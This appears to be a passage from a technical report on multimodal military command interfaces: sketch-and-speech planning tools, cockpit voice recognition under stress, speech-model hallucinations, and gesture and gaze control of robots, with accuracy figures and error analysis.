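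The vehicle tests suggest that STP can cope with loud but fairly steady noise. The average level was 76 decibels in the moving vehicles and 91 in the laboratory, which is about 33 times the sound power. Accuracy fell by only 1.2 percentage points, a difference that could easily be chance with around 220 commands in each test. Unlike the vehicles, the laboratory presumably did not jolt the speakers' hands. Both speakers wore head-mounted noise-cancelling microphones, which the developers suspect contributed to the result. Two speakers are too few to show how the system would handle the range of voices in a brigade headquarters, and neither was under fire or short of sleep. Tests of voice commands in combat aircraft have shown that stress changes a voice in ways that vehicle noise does not.

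### Against the Command Post of the Future

Soldiers judged STP against the system they already had, the Command Post of the Future (CPOF), which was the US Army's main command-and-control system in the Iraq war from 2003. CPOF has three screens, and the user works by dragging items between them. It let commanders in different places share maps and talk over them, which was a large advance, but simple orders took many steps. In 2006 the QuickSet developers connected their interface to CPOF. They chose one example to compare the two methods, an order sending a unit to patrol a route between 0800 and 1600. In CPOF alone, the order took 11 steps and about a minute for an experienced user. With the new interface, the user drew the route while saying "Charlie company, patrol this route from oh eight hundred to sixteen hundred", and a tablet processed the order in six seconds.

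*Flexi-modal and Multi-Machine User Interfaces*, by Myers, Malkin and colleagues, describes an earlier attempt to give CPOF a richer interface. The Carnegie Mellon prototype took speech, handwriting, drawn symbols, laser pointing and typing, and used a camera to turn on the speech recogniser when the user faced the display. Users could switch channels in the middle of a task, for instance if an aircraft passed overhead. In a small test with untrained users, the prototype recognised 83.48% of drawings from a set of 41 gestures. This is higher than STP's 73%, but the set of symbols was much smaller.

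The prototype also had a convenient rule that "these units" always meant the units currently selected. A commander who had forgotten an earlier selection could say "these units" and get information on the wrong ones. No recogniser would detect this state error, because it could recognise every word correctly.

Between 2011 and 2013, the Army's Training and Doctrine Command invited 126 soldiers from four divisions to try STP. All had used CPOF, the Army's vehicle-mounted system or both. STP's developers trained them for 30 minutes and gave them a drawn COA to enter. In a questionnaire afterward, the soldiers rated STP as more usable than their previous systems in every area. The group's size and recent field experience make these ratings useful evidence of how well people like the interface. But the soldiers had just had a lesson from the people who built it, and half an hour is too short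 to reveal problems that become annoying only after a week or more of use.

In January 2013, 12 experienced CPOF users from one of these divisions each entered the same COA sketch with both systems in a timed comparison. The researchers varied which system came first so that practice would not favour either. The users placed units and graphics "235% faster" with STP. Read literally, this means 3.35 times the CPOF speed, which would cut a 20-minute job to about six minutes, a saving of 70%. But people often write "235% faster" when they mean 2.35 times as fast, which would cut the same job to about eight and a half minutes, a saving of 57%.

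Either saving is large, especially since the users had far more practice with CPOF. But they were copying a finished sketch, so they did not have to decide what the plan should be, which often takes up much of a staff's time. The study timed only the placing of symbols, not other planning steps such as assigning tasks or writing the order. The developers say that experts reported even greater savings on those steps.

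In another trial, a team of expert planners used STP to do the real planning for an exercise, while a second team used PowerPoint, which planners often preferred to CPOF because everybody knew it. Afterwards the PowerPoint team asked for STP for future exercises. This evidence is anecdotal, but the PowerPoint team had seen STP in use throughout an exercise.

### What 96% means for a whole plan

Take a plan with 50 symbols. At 96% accuracy, STP would get two of them wrong on average. If errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the chance that the whole plan is right is

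0.96⁵⁰ ≈ 0.13

or about 13%. For a 95% chance of a plan without errors, each symbol would need an accuracy of about 99.9%. In practice errors probably cluster, because one planner has an unusual accent or one symbol is easily confused and appears ten times. The average would still be two errors, but more plans would have none and some would have many.

Planners do correct errors, however, and STP makes this fairly easy. It immediately shows the result of each input on the map, in symbols every officer has learned. If STP mistakes a hostile platoon for a friendly one, the symbol's frame has the wrong shape and colour. The planner can pick the right symbol from the hypothesis list or say it again. If planners correct nine errors in ten, the average plan has 0.2 errors left, and the chance that a plan has none rises to about 82%.

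The fixed vocabulary also helps, because a grammar can't produce a unit type that doesn't exist or a fluent sentence that subtly changes the order. When it makes a mistake, it produces the wrong symbol from the official set, whose definite meaning a second officer can check. A written summary of a plan takes much longer to check, and two readers may understand it differently.

Some errors would still be hard to see. A platoon symbol differs from a company symbol only in having three dots above the frame instead of one bar, which a tired planner could miss on a crowded map. If the system misrecognises a spoken label and gives one unit another's number, the symbol still looks normal, as does a symbol placed 300 metres from where it should be. None of STP's tests measured how many errors planners failed to notice, though that would be a better measure of a finished plan's safety than the recogniser's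 accuracy.

### Why a correct symbol says little about intent

The brigade commander's order from the first section, to move a company to the bridge before dark, would be easy to enter in STP. The planner would mark the company, draw its route and an objective at the bridge, and give the time. These are all features with values, but the purpose of the move isn't among them, so the plan wouldn't help a company commander who finds the bridge down.

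The proposed tasks don't fill this gap. STP suggests resupply because a supply unit and a supply route are the kinds of symbol that a resupply task needs. But a planner might have put the same symbols on the map because the unit was meant to block the road, or to make the enemy expect an advance in that direction. The developers said that STP was not attempting automatic planning or plan recognition. The planner only has to glance at a wrong suggestion, because nothing happens until somebody ticks the box. If the same matching rule sent orders directly, a wrong guess would send out trucks.

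For this reason, STP's 96% and the battalion experiment's 34% can't be compared as machine and human scores. Even if STP had recorded all four battalion orders without a mistake, the company commanders would have faced the same difficulty when events no longer matched the plan.

### After 2015

By 2015 STP had reached two Army organisations and one Marine Corps organisation that run experiments, exercises and simulations. The Army office responsible for command-and-control software was considering it for wider use. The main obstacle was procurement, because the Army sets the budgets of its major systems years ahead. A new interface has to become an official requirement and then displace something already funded.

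STP does not seem to have become a standard Army planning tool. It is now a product of another company, Hyssos Tech, which published developer kits for it between June 2022 and June 2024. The *HyssosTech.Sdk.STP 0.3.0-preview* kit can generate orders in C2SIM, a standard format for passing orders between command systems and simulations. Its release notes also list a sample application with a cloud transcription service, which is a step towards the open dictation that the original designers avoided.

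The company claims more for STP than its developers did earlier. It says the software perceives planners' "implicit higher-order intentions", a phrase that also appears in Hyssos Tech's *xTechSearch 3 Semifinalists* entry for an Army technology competition. The listed outputs are tasks, a task matrix and parts of an operations order, which the earlier version already produced by matching symbols to task types. Without a test in which planners state their purpose and the software has to identify it, the earlier, more modest description is safer.

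According to *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning*, a US military news release published by DVIDS in July 2026, soldiers now also use Hyssos Tech's drawing interface to direct COA-GPT, an experimental Army system that drafts plans with generative AI. Leaders draw on a shared map to show the AI what they want. The programme manager, Amar Marathe, calls communicating intent to machines a major scientific hurdle. A drawing can show COA-GPT exactly where the objective is, but the system fills in far more of the plan than STP did.

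Colorado Politics' *Fort Carson soldiers develop app to plan convoys* (2026) describes platoon leaders who were still drawing convoy routes on plastic-covered maps with dry-erase markers and keeping the rest of the plan in Excel. Planning a convoy could take three days. Two soldiers wrote an app that cuts this to 30 minutes at most. It runs on Next Generation Command and Control, the Army's new system.

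Civilian researchers have moved from grammars to large language models. *SketchGPT* (Huang et al., 2025) lets users speak and draw directly over a program's screen to tell a model what they want. *CommSketch* (2026), a system for designers, sends a model the finished sketch and a transcript of what the user said while drawing, then shows the user the model's interpretation. This approach handles ideas that no grammar lists, but the transcript lacks the timing needed to link phrases to strokes. If a designer says "this one moves and this one stays" while touching two shapes, the model has to infer from the content which shape each phrase refers to. QuickSet used timing to link them and rejected any pair whose features conflicted. A language model has no such built-in check, so it can return a plausible interpretation of a phrase and a drawing that don't belong together.

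## Voice commands in combat aircraft: noise, acceleration and stress

Sketch-Thru-Plan kept its accuracy in loud vehicles, but speech recognition is harder in a fighter cockpit. Pilots wear oxygen masks, turns press them into their seats with several times their normal weight, and they have no sketch to correct a misheard word. Speech is still attractive because pilots have their hands on the controls and often need to look outside.

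Aircraft makers call voice-command technology direct voice input. By 1990 British researchers had flown speech recognisers in a BAC 1-11 airliner and a Tornado strike aircraft, and the US Air Force had prepared others for the experimental AFTI/F-16. The technology later entered service on the Eurofighter Typhoon.

### What a Typhoon pilot can say

The Typhoon's voice system has a vocabulary of about 200 words and controls a couple of dozen functions, including radar modes, displays, radio frequencies and target selection, according to Air & Space Magazine's *Under the Eurofighter's Hood*. A pilot can't use it to lower the wheels, drop bombs or fire the gun. In SAE International's *Eurofighter Ergonomics* (2001), a BAE Systems manager expected voice to control more functions in future, but not safety-critical systems or weapons release.

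The reason may be the system's accuracy. FlightGlobal reports a goal of more than 95% correct recognition in the cockpit, and at 95%, one command in 20 goes wrong. Under the rule in the first section, acting at that level without asking makes sense only if a wrong action is less than 20 times as bad as having to ask. A wrong radio frequency probably meets that test, since the pilot can see it and repeat the command, but an unintended bomb release clearly doesn't. Target selection is harder to judge. A misheard word could select the wrong aircraft, but the pilot must still fire by hand and so has a chance to notice the error.

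Published descriptions include no step in which the pilot approves a spoken command before the aircraft acts on it. The pilot learns from the result, such as a changed display, how the system interpreted the command. The aircraft can also answer spoken requests for information aloud, so the pilot doesn't have to look down.

Only 25 of the 200 words can be active at a time, so the recogniser has fewer wrong words to choose from. But a pilot who loses track of which words are active may make a state error by saying a valid command at the wrong moment.

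Each pilot also has to train the system to their own voice on the ground. According to another FlightGlobal article, the Eurofighter system accepts more than 100 commands from any voice. That article describes a simulator demonstration of a version by Britain's Defence Evaluation and Research Agency (DERA), so the two articles may concern different versions.

### How the cockpit changes a voice

*The Impact of Speech Under "Stress" on Military Speech Technology* (Vloeberghs, Verlinde and colleagues, 2000), the final report of a NATO research group with members from nine countries, sorts the causes of altered speech by the stage of speech production they affect. Acceleration and vibration move the jaw and tongue directly. Fatigue, drugs and dehydration change how the muscles respond. Noise makes people try to speak more clearly, while fear and workload affect how they plan a sentence. One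 cause can act at several stages. For example, strong vibration shakes the voice of a first-time helicopter passenger and may also frighten him.

Noise in a high-performance fighter commonly reaches 115 to 120 decibels. The helmet and earcups remove 15 to 20 decibels, which can leave about 100 at the pilot's ears. People in noise speak louder and at a higher pitch, a response called the Lombard effect. Their voices also carry more energy at high frequencies, and their vowels become more alike.

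A 1986 experiment found that noise at the speaker's ears harmed recognition more than noise at the microphone. A noise-cancelling microphone therefore leaves much of the problem unsolved, because the speaker still hears the engine and shouts over it. Another experiment found that Lombard speech, the altered speech people produce involuntarily in noise, caused more recognition errors than speech that was merely loud.

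The oxygen mask presses on the face and restricts the jaw. At high acceleration, the breathing system may also force air into the pilot's lungs to help keep the pilot conscious. This pressure stretches the vocal tract and changes the resonances that listeners and recognisers use to tell vowels apart.

*The Effects of High Sustained Acceleration on the Acoustic Phonetic Structure* (Bond, Moore and Anderson, 1986) is a preliminary study of speech under acceleration for the US Air Force. In the tests that Vloeberghs and colleagues summarise, two men wearing oxygen masks spoke at normal gravity and at six times normal gravity. At the higher level, both men's pitch rose and their vowels became more alike, but they didn't speak louder. Two speakers are too few to estimate how pilots in general would sound, and the researchers didn't run the recordings through a speech recogniser.

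Vibration has similar effects on pitch and vowels and also makes the voice shake. In American laboratory and flight tests, the vibration of 1980s helicopters had little effect on the accuracy of speech recognisers. Accuracy did fall in a British test that used stronger vibration, which its author expected in the next generation of helicopters.

### Why training on calm speech fails

A recogniser of that period stored a statistical description of each speech sound, built from recorded speech. This description might include the first formant, the lowest resonance of the vocal tract. In a sample that the NATO group published, the first formant of one sound averaged 411 hertz in neutral speech and 586 hertz when speakers imitated anger.

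Suppose the recogniser was trained on calm recordings in which this sound averages 411 hertz and a neighbouring sound averages 600 hertz. Suppose also that both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 60 hertz, an invented figure. A measurement of 586 hertz is then about 68 times as likely for the neighbouring sound as for the correct one. Real recognisers use many measurements, and the others may outweigh this one, but stress shifts several of them together.

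The NATO group defined "unstressed" for practical purposes as the speaker's state while recording the training samples. By that definition, a pilot who trains the system in a quiet room on the ground is under stress throughout even a routine flight.

### SUSAS: acted anger and real roller coasters

The best-known dataset on the problem is SUSAS (Speech Under Simulated and Actual Stress), which John Hansen and colleagues collected mostly between 1985 and 1988. It has more than 16,000 utterances from 32 speakers. Most are single words from a list of 35 used in aircraft communication, including easily confused pairs such as "six" and "fix".

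For the simulated part, nine men said the words in styles such as fast, loud and angry. They also said them while steadying an unstable marker on a screen, and while hearing 85-decibel noise through headphones. For the actual part, seven people said the words on a roller coaster and on a free-fall ride that dropped them about 100 feet. The researchers added four Apache helicopter pilots in 1993.

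In the published sample of the simulated speech, average pitch was 145 hertz in neutral speech, 160 in the headphone noise and 253 in acted anger. Pitch also rose on the rides, but the changes were 50% to 100% larger than those for acted anger or loudness. Riders also lengthened their consonants and shortened their vowels. The acting was therefore a fair guide to how a voice changes, but it understated the size of the changes.

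DERA ran two recognisers on the recordings, neither of them trained on the SUSAS speakers. One had a vocabulary of only the 35 words on the list, and the other had a vocabulary of 20,000 words.

| Speech | Correct, 35-word vocabulary | Correct, 20,000-word vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 86% | 40% |
| Average of the simulated conditions | 77% | 29% |
| Acted anger | 54% | 14% |
| Free-fall ride | 44% | 0% |
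| Roller coaster | 30% | 2% |

The smaller vocabulary helped in every condition, which supports the Typhoon's limit of 25 active words. IBM's ViaVoice, a commercial dictation program with 64,000 words, recognised 38.6% of the neutral words and none of the words spoken under actual stress. The neutral score was low partly because the researchers had to splice each word into a sentence spoken by someone else and didn't train the program to either voice.

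The whole drop can't be blamed on fear, because the rides also added wind, mechanical noise, other passengers' screams and changing g-forces, and the riders were different people from the nine men in the simulated tests. The combined effect may matter most to a cockpit designer, since a pilot in trouble faces all of these at once. But the data can't show whether a quieter cockpit or a calmer pilot would help more.

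Workload alone seems to reduce accuracy less. The 35-word recogniser got 87% right when speakers were doing the easier version of the screen task, about the same as for neutral speech. In a separate British test, speakers dictated car number plates in the phonetic alphabet ("alpha", "bravo"), first at about one every 4.5 seconds and then at one every 2.75 seconds, which was too fast for them to keep up. Accuracy fell only from 98.4% to 97.0% for a recogniser trained on recordings from the same task. It fell from 91.0% to 83.7% for a general-purpose recogniser, which was tested in detail on one speaker with a suitable accent.

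One remedy researchers tried was to train the recogniser on several speaking styles. This improved recognition of speakers it had been trained on, but made recognition worse in a system meant for any speaker, probably because people's voices change in different ways under stress. These results favour training the system on each pilot's voice, as long as the recordings include more than calm speech.

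The other remedy was to correct the signal before recognition. In one experiment, correcting for both stress and noise raised average word accuracy on noisy, stressed speech from 30.3%, but only to 57.3%. The method required people to label the speech sounds by hand, so it couldn't have worked in flight.

### Under an hour of real emergencies

The NATO group also collected recordings of real emergencies. In one, a fighter crew was lost in ground fog, and their stuck transmitter broadcast their conversation until they decided to eject. Both crew members landed safely. In another, an F-16 lost oil pressure and its engine seized more than five miles from an airfield. The pilot, who had sounded fairly calm, became very excited and then glided to a safe landing. In a third, which is part of SUSAS, two of the Apache pilots ran low on fuel at night near an unfamiliar airport.

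These three recordings total 53 minutes, including silences, and have seven speakers. None comes from combat. The group's published recognition tests used the number plates and the SUSAS word list, so they don't show how well a recogniser would have worked on speech from the fog or the engine failure.

Vloeberghs and colleagues concluded that a shortage of recordings had held back the whole field, and that battlefield stress was hard to simulate. Pešán, Juřík and colleagues (2024) have since recorded 90 people during a stress test and measured their heart activity, skin response and temperature. These recordings are much better for separating the effects of stress from those of noise, but the participants did not face the danger of combat. Armed forces may hold cockpit recordings from combat, but almost none are public.

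Training pilots to sound calm is unlikely to solve the problem fully. Van Puyvelde, Neyt and colleagues (2018), in *Voice Stress Analysis*, point out that the voice is linked to the autonomic nervous system, which people don't control at will. Stress also affects people's decisions, a separate problem that the USS *Vincennes* case illustrates later.

### Word error rate

Tests of single words can simply count the right answers. For whole sentences, researchers use the word error rate:

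WER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of words the system replaced with another word, D the number it left out, I the number it added, and N the number of words the person said. A lower rate is better, and the rate can exceed 100% if the system adds enough words.

The word error rate formula counts all words equally. Suppose a controller says, "Raven, do not engage track two one", which has seven words. If the recogniser writes "now" for "not", it makes one substitution, and the error rate is 1/7, or 14%, but the meaning of the order is reversed. If it instead writes, "Raven, don't engage tracks two one", it makes two substitutions and one deletion, and the error rate is 43%, but a pilot would still understand the order correctly. A low word error rate is therefore weak evidence of safety unless somebody also checks which words were wrong.

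### Current models on radio traffic

Speech recognition has improved greatly since SUSAS. Many recent tests use OpenAI's Whisper, which can transcribe any sentence without a list of commands. No test of a current model on military cockpit speech appears to be public, so civil air traffic control speech is the closest substitute. It has compressed radio sound, clipped phrases and call signs, but hardly any of the acceleration or fear.

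*ATCCaps* (2026) tested a version of Whisper further trained on air traffic speech. Its word error rate was 14.85% on the paper's own dataset and 20.02% on recordings from another collection. If errors were independent, the lower rate would leave only about 20% of ten-word transmissions free of errors. Some clustering of errors would raise that share, but it would still be far below what an order to a weapon would need.

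The remaining errors were often in long call signs, place names and dense phraseology, which identify who should act and where. A misrecognised call sign has the same result as a reference error, because a clear instruction goes to the wrong aircraft. *ATCCaps* also tested a model that matched recordings with call signs. It was right about 89% of the time on the dataset's own recordings and about 76% on the other collection. A system trained on one set of radios and accents may be much less accurate on another, which is a concern for any air force that operates with allies.

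These rates aren't comparable with the Typhoon's 95% target, because the Typhoon chooses among 25 words in a voice it has been trained on, while the air traffic model transcribes unrestricted speech from unfamiliar speakers. Imperfect recognition is still useful when people can catch the mistakes easily. In a simulator at Frankfurt Airport in the summer of 2022, speech recognition cut air traffic controllers' typing by more than half, according to *How speech recognition software can improve air traffic control*, from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), which helped to build the system.

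### Words nobody said

Modern recognisers also make a mistake that the word error rate measures poorly. *Out of the Box, into the Clinic?* (2025), a study of speech recognition for older patients, separates three kinds of error. In a mishearing, the system confuses similar sounds, such as "this guy" and "the sky". In looping, it repeats words it has already written. In a hallucination, it writes fluent text unrelated in sound or meaning to what the person said, apparently because patterns from its training outweigh the audio.

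Hallucinations also occur when nobody has spoken. The word error rate is then undefined, because N, the number of words spoken, is zero. A system can therefore score well on every standard test and still invent orders between real commands. To measure these hallucinations, researchers count how many recordings without speech produce any text.

Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, found that the large version of Whisper wrote something for 86.88% of such recordings and the small version for 72.63%. An earlier test, cited in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026), found a rate of 40.3% for the large version. The gap shows that the rate depends heavily on the choice of recordings, and it also varies with their length. Even the lower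 figure would be intolerable for a microphone left open throughout a flight. The Typhoon's older design limits the damage in one respect, because noise can at worst trigger a wrong command from its short list.

Speech models other than Whisper also have this fault. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), a paper on whispered speech, tested four other speech models on noise without speech, and they produced text for 25.2% to 35.5% of the files. The paper's own model, trained to account for uncertainty in the signal, did so for 4.5%. The developers assembled the test set themselves, so an independent test on cockpit noise would be more convincing.

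The invented text is often a repeated acknowledgement, a stock phrase from video subtitles or a filler. On a military radio net, an acknowledgement may be the most dangerous of these, because anyone reading the transcript would think the pilot had received the order. *SCOPE* (2026) uses a language model to monitor readbacks between pilots and air traffic controllers. If such a monitor works from transcripts, a misheard call sign could set off a false alarm, and an invented acknowledgement could hide that nobody answered.

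A push-to-talk button is a partial fix. It keeps most of the silence away from the recogniser, but the pilot's breathing and the cockpit warnings still get in while the button is down. Another partial fix is to alter the model's internal activity. Aparin and colleagues found that this activity differs when Whisper is about to hallucinate, and shifting it away from that pattern cut the large version's hallucination rate from 86.88% to 27.33%, with a small loss of accuracy on real speech.

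Another approach is to let the speech model transcribe the command and then flag anything that looks invented. Jasiński, Barański and colleagues (2026), in *From Text Metrics to Model Internals*, compared several ways to do this on real speech. Methods that examined only the text got worse without a correct transcript for comparison, which would not be available in flight. Methods that used the model's internal states worked better, and combining these with the text worked best. A cockpit system could use such a flag to ask the pilot to repeat the command, but it would first have to be tested on people speaking through masks at high acceleration.

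## Gesture and gaze: robot control, headsets and the problem of the unintended look

Infantry soldiers signal with their hands when noise drowns out their voices or the enemy might hear them. The US Army has a field manual of these signals, so a gesture interface can start from a vocabulary soldiers already know. People look at things whether or not they want to give an order, so gaze input needs no vocabulary and is very fast, but it is also very easy to misread.

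### From a gloved hand to a robot

*A Multimodal Interface for Real-Time Soldier-Robot Teaming* (Barber, Howard and Walter, 2016) describes an Army Research Laboratory-funded interface for ground robots. The soldier gives orders by voice or with an instrumented glove, and a tablet shows a map, the robot's video and the current command.

The glove contained motion sensors and strips along the fingers that detected bending. The user closed their fist to start a gesture and opened it to end one, so the software could ignore other hand movements. Eight gestures gave simple orders such as "forward" and "pause". The glove also recognised pointing, but the robot's commands did not use it yet. The speech recogniser accepted only phrases from a fixed grammar, and every order had to begin with the robot's call sign, as in "husky, navigate to the car near the building". In earlier tests it had recognised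 98.96% of a set of robot navigation commands.

Each recogniser produces text and a confidence value. A module called the input handler discards anything below a set confidence. If the soldier is speaking and gesturing at once, the handler waits for both to finish. The execution monitor then compares the command with the robot's current state and turns simple orders directly into messages for the robot. Other orders go through language software, which has to connect a phrase such as "the car near the building" to objects in the robot's map.

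This last step is difficult because the software could express up to 2,341,684 combinations of objects, regions, actions and constraints. A first model predicts from the wording which kinds are relevant, and a second model searches only those. Across the 43 training instructions, this left an average of 4,528 possibilities per phrase, about 0.2% of the maximum.

The researchers timed each stage separately, using 1,600 gestures and 56 spoken commands.

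| Stage | Median time |
|---|---|
| Gesture recognition | 0.007 milliseconds |
| Speech recognition | 6.5 milliseconds |
| Language understanding | 559.9 milliseconds |
| Sending the order and getting the robot's response | 2.9 milliseconds |

A spoken order therefore took about 0.57 seconds to process after the soldier stopped speaking, well within the two-second target. This figure is the sum of each stage's median time, not a timing of whole orders, but the language stage accounts for 98% of it, so the difference is probably small. Saying the order takes additional time, several seconds for one of the longer ones, which told the robot which side of a barrel to pass on its way to a hydrant behind a building.

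The language software converted all 56 commands correctly, but with a sample this small, the true error rate could still be as high as about 5%. The commands also followed seven templates with only four kinds of object, and soldiers in the field would phrase their orders less neatly.

Two of the design's rules could delay or block an order to stop. Because the input handler waits for both channels, a soldier who makes the pause gesture in mid-sentence must finish the sentence before the robot gets the order. The execution monitor also ignores "pause" if its records show that the robot has already paused. If those records are out of date and the robot is moving, the order never reaches it. This resembles a state error, except that the machine's record of the state is wrong, rather than the operator's understanding of it. Repeating a stop order does no harm, so it would be safer to send every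 one immediately.

Users seem to like such interfaces. *Field Assessment Of Multimodal Communication For Dismounted Human-Robot Teams* (2015) reports a positive first reaction to its prototype, although participants wanted more intuitive gestures and a clearer view of the robot's reasoning. *Technological Evaluation Of Gesture And Speech Interfaces For Enabling Dismounted Soldier-Robot Dialogue* (Kattoju, Barber and colleagues, 2016) found that people needed little training to make gestures a glove could recognise. But people commanding a robot reported the lowest workload when they used speech alone, and adding speech to gestures made little difference. Soldiers drove a robot no better with a glove than with a handheld controller, though they liked the idea.

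### A left turn that came out as "stop"

The average accuracy of a gesture recogniser can hide important errors. In *Multi-Modal Interaction for Robotic Mules*, Taylor, Quist and colleagues (2014) tested an interface for a "robotic mule", a vehicle that carries a squad's equipment. The user held a smartphone whose motion sensors tracked one arm. The software reconstructed the phone's path and compared it with a library of recorded gestures, stretching or compressing the timing to find the best match.

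Thirteen people, mostly software engineers, made each of five gestures at least 25 times. The recogniser got 88.9% of the 1,688 gestures right.

| Gesture | Correct | Most common errors |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | 97.2% | Not recognised, 2% |
| Turn left | 58.7% | Read as "stop", 38% |
| Turn right | 98.5% | Read as "stop", 1% |
| Stop | 98.1% | Read as "forward", 2% |
| Follow me | 92.2% | Read as "forward", 3%; read as "stop", 3% |

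Errors on the left-turn signal lowered the average most, but a mule that stops instead of turning is mainly a nuisance. The recogniser also misread about seven of the 368 stop signals as "forward", which could injure somebody.

Recognition of the left turn depended on how people held the phone, and rose to 78% for four users who started with their arm in a slightly different position. Quick, crisp movements worked better than casual ones because the software used sudden acceleration to detect the start of a gesture. A tired soldier's signals would presumably be less crisp, but the test didn't include fatigue, rough ground or a moving vehicle.

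The choice of gesture created another risk. The Army's signal for a left turn uses the left arm, but the phone tracked only the right, so the developers used a mirror image of the right-turn signal. The mirrored gesture already meant "slow down", and a soldier giving that order to a driver could accidentally turn the robot. About 17% of the 58 Army signals that Taylor and colleagues analysed have different meanings in different contexts, so a recogniser can identify the movement correctly and still misread the order.

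They also tested speech with five people and 520 commands, while a recording of a large robot played at 75 to 95 decibels. Average accuracy was 91.7%, but "stop" was the worst of the eight commands, at 78.5%. Most errors were failures to recognise anything, so after a failed "stop" the robot would keep going. If failures are independent, two spoken stops would both fail about 4.6% of the time, while a spoken stop and a stop gesture would both fail about 0.4% of the time, provided either one can stop the robot on its own.

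### Asking before acting

Soar Technology, which developed the mule interface with the Army, also built the Smart Interaction Device (SID). *A Multi-Modal Intelligent User Interface for Supervisory Control of Unmanned Platforms* (Taylor, Frederiksen and colleagues, 2012) describes it as software that mediates a dialogue between a user and an unmanned vehicle. It takes speech, gestures and sketches, asks the user to clarify unclear orders, and then translates the orders into the vehicle's own commands.

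If the user tells an aircraft to move but gives no destination, SID can ask, "Where do you want me to go?" The user can touch the map and answer, "Here." SID also responds when an order refers to a route that doesn't exist or when recognition fails. In one map-based version, the user sees the recognised words, corrects them if necessary and sends them deliberately. SID then follows the vehicle's progress, and the user can ask what it is doing.

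This is better than the pass-or-discard threshold in the Army glove interface, because the user learns what is missing and only has to supply that part. But the software must detect that something is missing. An order that names a valid unit and a valid route passes even if the commander meant another route. Given the order to move a company to the bridge, SID could ask which of four bridges the commander meant. It would need information about the damage and the purpose of the move to ask whether the company should still go.

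An incomplete or unmatched order triggers these questions. Under the rule in the first section, the consequences of a mistake should count as well, so a weapon order might need a question even when every field is complete. Checking the words on a screen distracts a soldier on patrol, who needs to look at the surroundings.

Charles River Analytics, a US research company, advertises a system called SHEPARD that relies more on inference. It combines voice and gestures with the operational context to model what the operator wants. Such a system could ask the operator fewer questions, but when it infers wrongly and doesn't ask, the operator learns of the mistake from what the robot does.

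### What one degree of error means

People see sharply only near the centre of their view, so their eyes move in quick jumps, called saccades. The pauses between jumps, called fixations, typically last a fifth to a third of a second. Many eye trackers shine infrared light at the eye and film the pupil and the light's reflection. The user first looks at a few known points so the software can calculate how the image of the eye relates to the direction of gaze. The software then groups nearby measurements into fixations.

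Gepner, Simonin and Carbonell (2007), in *Gaze as a Supplementary Modality for Interacting with Ambient Intelligence Environments*, give the accuracy of the trackers of that time as 0.5 degrees. If the angular error is θ and the target is at distance d, the sideways error is

e = d × tan θ

| Target | Error at 0.5° | Error at 1° |
|---|---|---|
| 1:50,000 map on a screen 60 cm away | 0.52 cm, or 262 m on the ground | 1.05 cm, or 524 m on the ground |
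| Vehicle 100 m away | 0.9 m | 1.7 m |
| Building 1 km away | 8.7 m | 17.5 m |

The error in range can be far larger. A soldier whose eyes are 1.7 metres above flat ground looks down by only 0.97 degrees to see a point 100 metres away. If the tracker's estimate is one degree too low, the line of sight meets the ground at 49 metres. If it is one degree too high, the line passes above the horizon and never meets the ground. Gaze is therefore much better for choosing between visible objects that the computer already knows about than for marking a spot on bare ground. Gepner and colleagues suggest that speech can supply the range.

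Even choosing between objects is unreliable when they are close together. If two unit symbols are one centimetre apart on a screen 60 centimetres away, and errors along the line between them are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees, choosing the symbol nearest the measured gaze would pick the wrong one about 17% of the time. At two centimetres apart, the error rate falls to about 3%. Zooming in is an easy remedy on a map, but it isn't available when the commander is looking at two vehicles parked side by side.

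Vibration makes gaze input less reliable, particularly in a headset. When the head shakes, a reflex turns the eyes the opposite way to keep the view of the world steady. A helmet display moves with the head, so the same reflex pulls the eyes off its symbols. If the helmet slips, the tracker also moves relative to the eyes and its calibration is no longer accurate.

### The Midas touch

Even with a perfectly accurate eye tracker, people would still look at things they don't want to select. Robert Jacob, an early researcher on eye-controlled computers, called this problem the "Midas touch", after the king who turned everything he touched to gold. Gepner and colleagues trace it to the two ways the brain controls the eyes. Sometimes people direct their gaze on purpose, and sometimes a movement or a bright object attracts it. A tracker records the same kind of fixation in both cases. A commander's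 eyes will go to a flashing warning or an unexpected vehicle before the commander has decided what to do about it.

The simplest remedy is dwell time, where the system acts only after the user has looked at one place for long enough. Reliable typing by gaze on a virtual keyboard requires dwells of 600 milliseconds to one second. Gepner and colleagues used a shorter time for a map. Their software waited about 170 milliseconds, drew a blue circle where the user was looking, and moved the map view if the gaze stayed there for another 200 milliseconds. The few people who tried it found it comfortable. A mistake only changed the view, so the user could undo it by looking somewhere else.

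A longer dwell time prevents more unintended selections, but not all of them, and it slows down every intended one. If a commander makes three fixations a second and just 1% of them last longer than the dwell time, the system will make nearly two unintended selections a minute. These mistakes won't be spread evenly, because people look longest at whatever is confusing or important, so the system is likely to select an enemy unit that the commander is only studying.

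A separate confirming act, such as pressing a button or saying "select", lets people look around without selecting anything. But it takes up a hand or the voice, and it can get out of step with the gaze, as the eyes often move to the next item before the finger has finished pressing. With fixations this short, a delay of 300 milliseconds can attach the press to the wrong object, which is a reference error. Highlighting the selected object would show the error, but Gepner and colleagues advise against visual feedback to eye movements because a moving highlight attracts the eyes. A highlight that appears only after the button press might be a reasonable compromise.

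The third remedy, which they prefer, is to take the command from speech and use gaze only to find out what words such as "that" and "there" refer to. Stray looks then have no effect when the user isn't speaking. However, the system depends on speech recognition, which is difficult in noise, and must work out which of several fixations belongs to which word. Sketch-Thru-Plan's developers had an easier version of this problem, because people rarely touch a map by accident.

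Gepner and colleagues expected that users might glance at an object while planning or speaking a command, and would almost certainly look at it afterwards to check the result. The later look is more dependable, but it comes too late for a system that acts at once. It may also be misleading, because if the wrong unit starts to move on the map, the commander will look at that one. A system that uses this look to infer what the commander meant could treat its own mistake as correct.

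### Predicting a choice from gaze

Gaze can nevertheless reveal a choice before a person announces it. In a 2015 experiment by Chien-Ming Huang and colleagues, one person asked another for sandwich ingredients laid out in front of them. Software that used only the requester's gaze predicted the requested ingredient with 76% accuracy, and its correct predictions came about 1.8 seconds before the spoken request.

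That is enough time for a computer to load information about an object the user will probably ask about, but the prediction isn't accurate enough to act on in most cases. Under the rule in the first section, a computer that is right 76% of the time may act without asking only when a mistake would be less than about 4.2 times as bad as asking.

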